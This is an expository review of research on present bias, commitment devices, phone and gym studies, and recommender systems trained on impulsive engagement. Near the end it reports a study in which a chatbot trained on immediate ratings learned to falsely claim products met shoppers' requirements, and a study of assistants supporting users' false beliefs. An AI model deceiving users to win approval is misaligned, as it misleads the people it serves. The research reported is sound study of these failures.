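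The average β from an experiment does little to show whether a particular change of mind is a lapse. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that lasting differences in people's time preferences explain at most 2% of the variation in how the Berkeley participants revised their plans. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, switching to less healthy food on one occasion correlated only weakly with switching on another (0.2 to 0.33). Some of this instability may be measurement error. Even so, an adviser who knows that people are present-biased on average, and saw a particular person give in last week, has little basis for deciding whether that person's change of mind today is a lapse.

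## Everyday choices, commitment and what people say they want

A single change of mind is hard to interpret, but people decide whether to exercise or look at their phones hundreds of times a year. Economists who study these decisions outside the laboratory can see which lapses recur and how much money and time people lose to them. Sometimes they also ask people what they would rather have done. But they have less control over the circumstances than in a laboratory, and they can't tell from a gym's records whether an absent member was ill, busy or unwilling.

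### Paying for visits that never happen

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. At two of the clubs, people could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits. Members who paid monthly came an average of 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. Four in five would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits.

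An economist who saw only the contracts and assumed that people predict their own behaviour correctly would conclude that these members exercised at least twice a week. The members may have believed this too. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month, the average answer was 9.5 times. Members of the clubs went 4.2 times a month on average. The people surveyed were not these members, but attendance was similarly low among men and women of nearly all ages, so the comparison is probably fair.

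People can overpay without misjudging themselves. A sophisticated person might choose the monthly fee because it makes each visit free, which would encourage them to go. But this doesn't explain why members were so slow to cancel. They let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, at a cost of $187, although they only had to send a note or cancel at the club.

Suppose cancelling takes effort worth $15, each day's delay wastes $1, and β is 0.7. Cancelling today costs the full $15. Cancelling tomorrow costs $16, but today that counts for only 0.7 × $16 = $11.20. A naive member therefore puts it off until tomorrow, then does the same the next day. A sophisticated member knows this could go on for a long time. Waiting a week would cost $22, which counts for $15.40 today, so they would rather cancel today than wait that long.

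In DellaVigna and Malmendier's own calculation, the effort of cancelling varies from day to day, so even a naive member eventually cancels on an easy day. With a β of 0.7, naive members take more than 60 days on average to cancel, and a fifth take more than four months, as in the clubs. Sophisticated members take less than 15 days on average, even if β is as low as 0.5.

Naive present bias therefore fits both the overpayment and the delay. The fit is weaker than it looks, because the predicted delay would be too short if the effort varied much more. People with no self-control problem would also overpay and delay if they overestimated how efficient they will be next week. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this explanation is equally good, and think that pressure from sales staff may have contributed.

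### What people want, expect and do

People who chose the monthly contract seem to have expected to exercise, but they might have wanted to exercise even more than they expected to. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) measured what 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest wanted to do, expected to do and actually did over four weeks.

They asked members how often they would come if they received various payments per visit, from nothing to $12, and then paid some of them at random. To find out what members wanted, they also asked them how much each payment scheme was worth. Suppose someone expects to come eight times. If they are consistent over time, an extra $1 per visit is worth about $8 to them. If they value it at $10, the other $2 is what they would pay for the incentive to exercise more. On this measure, members valued each additional visit at $1.78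 to $3.00.

Carrera and colleagues estimated that members' β averaged 0.55, that members expected it to be 0.84, and that the later benefit of a visit was worth $9.66. They set δ to 1, which is reasonable over four weeks and avoids having to separate it from β. On a day when exercising takes effort equivalent to $7, the average member wants in advance to go, because the benefit is larger. They also expect to go, because they think the benefit will count for 0.84 × $9.66, or about $8.10. When the day comes, it counts for only about $5.30, so they stay at home.

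An observer with this kind of data can distinguish a member who doesn't care about exercise from one who cares but stays at home. The method assumes that small sums of money are worth the same to people whenever they get them, and that members who give odd answers err equally often in both directions.

### Commitments in both directions

Carrera and colleagues also offered members a simpler kind of commitment: $80 for certain, or $80 only if they came to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only good reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself. Even so, 49% of members chose it. When the target was 8 visits, 64% did, and when it was 16, 32% did.

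The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Present bias makes people exercise too little, so it gives them no reason to want this contract. The published version of *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021) reports that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Carrera and colleagues checked whether these people had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention, and found that neither explained the result. Without these findings, demand for the contracts to go more would be strong evidence that many members wanted to exercise more than they expected to.

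Some people may like to say yes, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something useless. Others may have misjudged what the contract was worth, and such mistakes don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will accept it, and about two-thirds of those who accept won't want it.

Commitment can also be a bad deal for people who do have self-control problems. Someone who is 90% sure of reaching 12 visits expects to lose $8 by accepting the contract. If they realise their chance is only 60%, they expect to lose $32. Carrera and colleagues told some members about their past attendance and warned them that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. These members became more aware of their present bias, and fewer of them accepted contracts to exercise more. Acceptance was also largely unrelated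 to estimates of people's actual and expected β.

A single accepted contract is therefore much weaker evidence than the theory of sophisticated agents suggests. Carrera and colleagues' measure based on the value of payments is more reliable for a group, because people who overvalue a payment offset those who undervalue it, but it is still noisy for any one person.

These problems also affect estimates of β based on commitment choices. In *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020) offered patients with high blood pressure in rural India commitment contracts to encourage doctor visits, then estimated present bias and naivety from the contracts the patients chose. Carrera and colleagues point out that this requires assuming that patients face no uncertainty about the future and that nobody accepts a contract by mistake. If the patients resembled the gym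 members, the second assumption would be badly wrong.

People who mean their commitments may still choose ones that are too weak. John's *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Their average savings rose a good deal, but 55% broke the plan and lost money. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action reports that John also reviewed other studies of commitment devices and found that often more than half of the people who adopted one failed to follow through. A broken commitment is therefore poor evidence that someone never cared about the goal, because they may have underestimated how large a penalty they would need.

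### Phone use, habit and self-control

Screen time is a better subject for this kind of study in one respect, because people can set and change their commitments every day. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used an app to record their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. A ranking algorithm trained on use would learn from those minutes with no data on how many of them people wanted to spend.

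When asked about the previous three weeks, 42% of participants said they had used their phones the right amount, and almost all the others said they had used them too much. Those who said too much would ideally have used their phones 34% less on average. The average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, no less on email or maps, and slightly more on music and podcasts.

Wanting less screen time does not show why people use their phones so much. One possible reason is habit, meaning that using the phone today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. But the rational addicts in Becker and Murphy's model form habits without having a self-control problem. The experiment therefore included two treatments, which the researchers assigned at random and independently of each other.

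A quarter of participants were paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, they still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because they were no longer being paid to cut down.

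The other treatment let 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Limits were optional, but 89% set ones that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep this commitment device for three weeks.

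Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model where temptation makes an hour on the apps seem worth a fixed sum more at the time than it does in advance. This sum does the same job as β. They estimated its size and effects as follows:

1. A bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour changes use by about 22 minutes.
2. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have done. If the limits remove all temptation, this is what temptation adds to the value of an hour.
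3. Participants with neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, which corresponds to $0.27 an hour. They therefore failed to foresee about a quarter of the temptation.
4. The bonus's lasting effects show that an extra minute a day for three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. If the extra use continues, these effects build on one another and roughly double it in the long run.

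Without temptation, people would therefore use the apps about 48 minutes less a day, a reduction of 31%. Half of that time is due to temptation directly and half to the habits it creates.

The 22-minute estimate is more secure than the 48-minute one because it comes directly from a randomised comparison. The effect of the limits shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. If habit doubles the effect of temptation, the limits' effect should have grown as old habits faded. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. People spent roughly half of the time the limits saved on other apps on their phones.

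The participants showed another failing that someone looking only for present bias would miss. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it started. Cutting down early would have weakened the habit and made the bonus easier to earn, and the model predicts that a fully forward-looking person would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day. The participants cut theirs by about 2 minutes, even though they understood habits well enough to predict quite accurately, when asked, that the bonus would have lasting effects.

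In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A helper who cut everyone's use by 31% would annoy many contented users and do too little for others. The researchers also warn that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the share may have changed.

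Most users would not be better off without the apps. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with estimates of what people gain from social media. Users can want to spend 48 minutes less on the apps and still be very glad to have them.

### Plans, commitment, stated ideals and regret

Suppose an observer wants to know how much time a person would, on reflection, choose to spend on their phone. The person might plan tonight to use it for an hour tomorrow, set a limit, say in a survey what they would ideally do, or look back on the day with regret. These four signals can imply different amounts of time.

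Plans are the easiest evidence to collect, and people make them whether or not they know they are biased. But plans go out of date when tastes change, as tastes may have in the snack experiment. Plans also reflect people's mistakes about themselves. The gym members may have planned nine visits because they expected exercise to be easier than it was, and if they had known how hard it would be, they might sensibly have planned five.

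Commitment seems to be more convincing evidence of what people want because they give something up for it. But an observer learns least from it about the people who may need the most help, since people who are naive about their present bias see no reason to commit. Before the phone experiment, only about 5% of people used an app to limit their screen time, although more than half thought they used their phones too much. When the researchers offered limits and guided people through setting them, nearly everyone set them. An observer who had assumed that people without limits were content with their phone use would have been wrong about a large share of them.

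Some people also commit themselves without fearing a lapse. *Conquering the inner couch potato* reports a laboratory study of choices about waiting and physical effort. A model in which people committed themselves to increase their motivation explained these choices better than one in which they expected their willpower to fail.

Stated ideals can reveal a problem that naive people do nothing about, but stating an ideal commits a person to nothing, and someone may say they want to use Facebook less because they think they ought to. Stated ideals also change with circumstances. In the three weeks before the bonus began, the people due to receive it used their phones almost as much as everyone else, but afterwards they reported wanting to cut their use by more. Allcott and colleagues suggest that they had hoped to cut down early and were disappointed with themselves. If so, the survey partly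 measured that disappointment rather than how much phone use they thought best.

Regret has the advantage that the person now knows what the choice was like. The question about ideal phone use has some of this advantage, because it was about the three weeks just past. But people may give too little weight to a pleasure that is over, as they do to one that is far away. Suppose someone took a treat yesterday that was worth 12 to them, and so missed a benefit worth 10 today. If both count at full weight, they chose well. If yesterday's pleasure now counts for half, they compare 6 with 10 and regret the choice. People might also regret a sensible choice that turned out badly, such as leaving the umbrella at home on a day with little chance of rain.

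An observer can be more confident in a measure of self-control when it agrees with other measures. In the phone experiment, people who set tighter limits also tended to want a larger reduction, report more symptoms of addiction and place a higher value on the bonus. At the gym, accepting a contract was unrelated to the other measures of self-control. This difference is a good reason to trust the phone limits more than the gym contracts. Allcott and colleagues add that their participants kept their limits for weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about something unfamiliar.

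However, these signals may agree only because they share a cause, so their agreement does not prove what a person wants on reflection. A person who has absorbed the idea that social media is a waste of time might set tight limits, report an ideal of half an hour and feel guilty after an hour, even if they would reject the idea after thinking it through.

When someone wants to go past a limit they set, an observer has to decide whether they have a good reason to continue. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how long people had to wait before they could override a limit, from zero to 20 minutes, and did not let other participants override their limits. If temptation fades quickly, someone who must wait two minutes is less tempted when they decide than someone who can continue immediately. They also know much more about their evening than they did when they set the limit the day before. A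 request to continue after a short wait might therefore be better evidence of what they want than either the original limit or an immediate override. How long the wait should be depends on how fast temptation fades, which Allcott and colleagues were still studying in June 2026.

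## Recommender systems that learn from impulsive use

A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in a feed, learns mostly from what people do while they are scrolling. Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, watching a video or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. People do these things with the post in front of them, so a system that predicts them well has learned the weights people give to short-term and long-term rewards at that moment. These may differ from the weights they had when they planned their evening.

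The system also chooses what to offer, which can make the problem worse. The tempted person from the earlier sections, with a β of 0.5, picks a clip worth 6 now over a tutorial worth 10 later, so the system learns to show clips first. It then looks for even more tempting clips. One is worth 9 now but costs 4 tomorrow in lost sleep. In the moment this clip counts for 9 − 2 = 7, which beats the first clip's 6, but at full weight it is worth only 5. Replacing the first clip with this one raises engagement but leaves the person worse off. A smoker's cigarettes are much the same every day, whereas a system with millions of posts to choose from can keep finding more tempting ones.

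### When longer sessions are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this can happen even on a platform whose owners care only about their users' happiness. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

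In their model, a user looks at one item after another, and an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2" share control of when to stop. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as the user still wants more.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
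- p is the content's "moreishness", the chance that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

Until system 2 has had enough, the user sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, further items have no value, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. The expected number of items, T, and the expected value of the session, S, are therefore

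T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 is sophisticated, so it foresees the unwanted items, and the user stays away altogether if S would be negative. The table shows some cases with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
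| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

Combining the two formulas shows when more engagement means less value:

S = v̄/(1 − q) − W × T.

The first term is the total value of the items the user wanted, and the second is the value lost by spending time on all the items. Longer sessions help the user only if they add more than W of wanted value per extra item. Moreishness by itself adds no wanted value, so each extra item it causes leaves the user worse off by W.

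The very moreish feed and the one that stays interesting for longer both produce sessions averaging nine items, but the first is worth 1 to the user and the second 9. Even a platform that recorded every session length could be unable to tell such feeds apart, because swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of lengths. For example, if items are worth 4 each, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 is worth 14 per session, while one with the two numbers swapped is worth 2.

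The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit without warning. As p rises from 0, sessions grow from five items to ten, and the results of the company's experiments keep improving. Once p passes 5/6, a visit is no longer worthwhile, so the user quits "cold turkey".

Not all moreish content is bad for people. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised the average value of an item from 2 to 2.4, a session would be worth 6 instead of 5. Engagement can also be a poor guide to value when nobody is acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos might have q = 0.9 and v̄ = 1.3, so ten items would be worth only 3, while a short series of five would have been worth 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer at a lower value per item.

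Other data can help a platform estimate p. If users say they wanted to see five items and they saw nine, the gap of four equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. A platform could also insert a suggested break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. People who still want more will carry on, so if many leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. When people differ in what else they could be doing, greater moreishness drives some away and keeps the others for longer. It is therefore another warning sign if visitor numbers fall as sessions lengthen.

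### Two systems compared with changing weights

A user in this model has two sets of values, and only one has any influence at a given moment. By contrast, someone with changing weights has one set of rewards and always compares them, but sometimes with weights they would not have chosen in advance.

The present-bias model and the two-system model can still produce identical behavior. For example, for a person who has already seen everything they came for, each further clip might mean losing sleep worth 1 tomorrow and have an 80% chance of looking good enough to give a pleasure of 0.7 now. With a β of 0.5, the lost sleep counts for only 0.5 now, so they watch whenever the clip looks good. If they are naive and always expect to stop after one more, they watch an average of four extra clips. The two-system model with p = 0.8 gives the same average.

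An adviser would judge the damage differently in the two models. With changing weights, the pleasure is a real reward, so each extra clip is a net loss of 0.3 and the four add up to a loss of 1.2. Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's values, so the same four clips are a loss of 4. They assume this standard, and session lengths can't confirm it.

These users behave differently from one another when the stakes change. If there is an exam tomorrow and each clip takes away sleep worth 2, the person with changing weights counts that loss as 1 and stops watching. The user with two systems might decide not to open the app that evening, but once they opened it, they would stay as long as usual. A naive person would never avoid the app for fear of staying too long.

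*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) proposes a model in which each item has an enrichment value u and a temptation value v, and people choose the item with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v. When they rate an item afterwards, they use the same formula with a larger λ, so the weights depend on whether they are choosing or rating, rather than on delay. Suppose a documentary has u = 10 and v = 2, and a thriller has u = 4 and v = 9. If λ = 0.3 when choosing, the person watches the thriller, which scores 7.5 to the documentary's 4.4. If λ = 0.7 when rating, they would rate the documentary higher, by 7.6 to 5.5.

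Recommending the documentary may not help, since people can ignore it. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore choose recommendations by how much enrichment people will actually gain compared with what they would do otherwise. The thriller may be the best recommendation for someone who would otherwise scroll through bad news. Recommending nothing may be best for a student avoiding revision. The method did better than the alternatives in simulations and on a public set of film ratings, but it relies on the assumption that ratings reflect enrichment more closely than choices do.

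### How far ahead a user must look

Users can also try to retrain a feed by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how patient they have to be. In the paper's model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive system decides for how long. The platform tries to maximise total engagement time, and updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving each time the user accepts or refuses a recommendation.

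In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and keep her listening for longer. Most other users of her music service are happiest with the singer, so the service plays those songs by default. If she accepts them, the service gets no signal to change. Refusing them would show that she differs from most users, but she would go without music for a while.

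Let the singer's songs be worth 8 to her at each step and calm music 10, and let γ be the factor by which she discounts each further step. Accepting the songs every time is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then getting calm music is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). She should refuse if γ is above 0.8, which corresponds to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of five steps. In general, the horizon must be longer than

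r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(a) is the reward from the tempting content and r(b) the reward from the better content. If the songs were worth 9.5, she would need to look 20 steps ahead. A user with a shorter horizon gives in every time, and the platform in effect trains her.

Two things can lower this burden. The first is having other users who share her preference. If enough of them would refuse the singer's songs often enough, the service does best by offering them calm music from the start, so nobody actually has to refuse the songs.

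The other is a button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. She can press it and still listen to some of the singer's songs, so she gives up less music to tell the service what she wants. If the effort of pressing it lowers her reward by 1, and the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music does, the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. If they keep her listening five times as long, it falls only to 4.7, so the button helps less with more gripping content.

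Shirali assumes that the reflective system discounts exponentially. If it also had a β of 0.5, the woman would need a horizon of nine steps instead of five, because the downside of refusing would come immediately and the calm music later. If she were also naive, she might plan to refuse the next song and never do it, like the gym members who put off cancelling. Shirali also assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of content is and that the platform responds perfectly to their behaviour. Real platforms seem to respond less well. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even with controls for that purpose.

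### Audits of Twitter and X

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

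Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking algorithm than with the most recent tweets. For political tweets, then, the algorithm that increased time spent did worse on users' stated preferences.

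The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and people felt worse about that side after reading them. Re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person said they wanted reduced anger and hostility. But people's stated preferences, though perhaps more reflective than their clicks, were still partisan. Most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

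The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, but weaker evidence that changing weights cause the difference. Participants rated tweets soon after reading them, so the study didn't compare judgements at different delays. Some may have said they didn't want angry tweets because they thought they shouldn't want them. The algorithm's small overall advantage also counts against the idea that engagement ranking mostly serves things people regret.

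A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared posts on X (formerly Twitter) with the general values, such as tradition, caring or independence, of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. The values users said they held had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

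The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They did not test this causally, and only about 65 of the 961 engagement events they analysed (6.8%) were replies. Someone may also be content, on reflection, to argue with people whose values they reject.

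### Return visits as a sign of value

If what people do during a session is misleading, their decision to come back may be more informative. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier et al., 2024) assumes that each session makes another visit more likely in two ways. Moreish content creates a strong impulse to return that fades quickly, while the effect of useful content fades slowly. In the main simulation, after one unit of time, the impulse falls to about 2% of its initial strength and the effect of usefulness falls to 37%.

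The paper proves that unlimited data on when someone returns and what they saw each time would reveal both effects. The system could then recommend whatever has the larger slow effect. In simulations, the method recovered the true values and gave users more of what was useful to them than a system that maximised engagement did.

The proof requires that what people see does not depend on when they visited before. Real recommender systems break this condition whenever they use a person's earlier visits to personalise a feed. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data generated by their own model, so its performance on real users is unknown.

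A more basic problem is that the theorem only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption. Habit is slow too, as the lasting effects of the payments in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed. An algorithm with data only on visits would have counted people's habitual use as evidence that the apps were useful. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit out. In their model, system 2 always decides whether to open the app, so a visit shows that system 2 expects to benefit. This is doubtful, because people sometimes find a feed open on their phone and don't remember why they opened it.

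Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media at researchers' request seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. People also use social media for reasons other than happiness, such as getting news or keeping up with friends. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that users endorse their use of a platform every time they return to it.

Companies already train recommender systems on signs that people will come back. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits, because actual returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks.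 About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth predicted this increase. Skimming many topics predicted the opposite, once the engineers allowed for how much each person had seen.

The engineers then rewarded the ranking system for recommendations that led to deeper sessions, and penalised it for images that people opened and closed almost immediately. In experiments lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action, such as a save or a search, by 0.36%. Time in the app and the number of weekly users each rose by about 0.1%. At first, the penalty applied to any view shorter than a second for all users, and less active users began to come back less often. The engineers fixed this by lowering the threshold to half a second for those users.

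Judged by visitor numbers, these results are mildly reassuring, because a feed that had only become more tempting should have driven some people away. But a stronger habit could also have produced them, and three or four weeks may be too short for people to tire of a habit and quit. Wang and colleagues measured success almost entirely by use. The closest they came to measuring users' own judgements was finding that people hid or reported posts less often after the penalty was introduced. A more direct test would be to ask a sample of returning users, a few days later, whether they were glad they had come back.

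### Assistants that learn from immediate approval

Chatbots raise a similar problem when developers train them on ratings people give at the end of a conversation, before acting on the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or none. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

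During training on immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while their average true score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the researchers instead trained chatbots on ratings that the shoppers gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase, both satisfaction and the true score rose. Another language model played the shoppers in training, but Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who were more satisfied and made better purchases with the chatbots trained on delayed ratings.

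These shoppers had false beliefs about the products, but the weights they put on present and future rewards never changed. Delayed ratings can correct false beliefs because people give them after learning the outcome. Delayed ratings are weaker evidence about whether giving in to temptation was a mistake, because someone who stayed up late talking to an entertaining chatbot may undervalue the fun once it is over.

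There is less evidence from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes people who sent AI-drafted messages in their relationships and later regretted it. One said "it wasn't me", and another wished they had listened to their own intuition. The study doesn't show that training on approval caused the AI assistant to write such messages, and it could detect regret only when people came back and told the assistant. Most people who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had supported, for example by ending a relationship or moving house, still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. A developer who took their silence for approval would wrongly count the most misled users as satisfied.

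## Rules for deciding which weights are the considered ones

Suppose a helper knew someone's rewards and weights exactly. The person is the tempted one from the earlier sections, whose β is 0.5. The treat worth 6 is dessert at a restaurant tonight, and the benefit of skipping it, worth 10, comes tomorrow. In the afternoon they want to skip dessert (5 against 3), but at the table they want to order it (6 against 5). The helper can predict both judgements and still not know which to act on, because the weights describe how the person compares rewards, not how they should.

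### Freezing, equalising and keeping the usual mix

In Armstrong's two-rate model, a person's short-term rewards lose value with delay faster than long-term ones. He considered three ways to restore consistency for this person and thought none of them was ideal.

The most obvious rule is to freeze the weights the person has today, so that a pleasure due in three turns keeps its present low weight when it arrives. The person then never reverses a plan, but as Armstrong says, this almost entirely destroys one of their sources of reward, because short-term rewards soon cease to matter. With γl = 0.95 and γs = 0.5, a unit of short-term reward ten turns ahead has only 0.16% of the weight of a unit of long-term reward. When that turn comes, the person would give up a pleasure worth 10 to avoid a long-term loss of 0.02.

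Setting the two rates equal has the opposite effect. The earlier treat gives 10 units of short-term reward and takes away 8 units of long-term reward two turns later. Under the original weights, the person plans to refuse it and then gives in. If both rates are 0.95, then from three turns ahead the pleasure counts for 8.6 and the loss for 6.2, so the person plans to take the treat and does. If both are 0.5, the case for taking it is stronger still. The person becomes consistent by always giving in, and they now plan for pleasures they used to ignore from a distance. Whether this is a fault depends on whether ignoring distant pleasures was part of the person's problem or part of what they value.

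Armstrong's remaining proposal is to preserve roughly the person's usual mix of indulgence and restraint. How much indulgence to keep depends on how the person sees their short-term pleasures. Someone who sees them as sins may want to be rid of them, which amounts to freezing. Someone who sees them as quirks may want to keep about as many as before, and someone who sees them as indulgences may want slightly fewer. The helper works out what the person's present rewards lead to in typical circumstances, then designs a new reward function that produces a similar life with less waste. For example, someone who eats dessert three nights a week, often a dull one because it is there, might have the three best desserts instead.

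This is the most humane of the three proposals, but a person's usual mix of weights partly reflects their surroundings. Someone who moved next door to a bakery would acquire more indulgent "considered" preferences, and the helper would preserve the scrolling of someone whose feed was tuned to tempt them. A record of how many desserts a person eats also doesn't show whether they regard eating them as a lapse or a harmless quirk, so the helper would have to ask.

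Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, replied to Armstrong that freezing seems correct by definition, because someone who follows a certain reward function and has to design a new agent now would rationally give it that same function. This gives the person a good reason not to accept equalised rates. But the argument applies equally at every moment. Three turns before the treat, the person would design an agent that refuses it, but with the treat in front of them, they would design one that takes it and refuses the next. Freezing needs little data, because the helper only has to know what the person would choose today if they could bind all their later choices, but the helper can't work out from this which day's weights to freeze.

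### Three rules from economics

Economists who say that present bias harms people must also decide which weights count, because whether someone has been harmed depends on that choice. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that even a small bias can severely harm naive people when an activity has immediate costs and sophisticated people when it has immediate rewards. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) discuss two standards that economists often use to judge such harm and propose another.

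The **long-run criterion** discounts outcomes exponentially at the rate δ, which amounts to setting β to 1. It favours skipping dessert, by 10 to 6. Gruber and Köszegi's case for cigarette taxes uses a similar standard. As Rasmusen (2012) explains, they maximise the utility of the first of a person's successive selves. The two standards agree about dessert because in the afternoon β multiplies both rewards. They can disagree if the first self has an immediate reward.

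The **every-self rule** treats the person at each time as a separate self and allows a change only if every self gains. It doesn't settle whether to skip dessert, because skipping makes the person better off by the afternoon's weights and worse off by the evening's. It can still support replacing the full dessert with a smaller one. Suppose the smaller dessert is worth 5 and leaves 7 of tomorrow's benefit. It is then better than the full dessert in the afternoon (6 against 3), at the table (8.5 against 6) and tomorrow (7 against 0).

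The every-self rule does not rank the smaller dessert above skipping, because tomorrow's self would get 7 instead of 10. This result assumes, as economists usually do when applying the rule, that tomorrow's self cares nothing about past pleasures. Bernheim and Rangel object that nobody can test this assumption, because nobody can choose the past. The assumption also has the absurd consequence that saving all one's consumption for the last day of life always satisfies the rule, even for someone with no present bias, because any change would leave the last self worse off.

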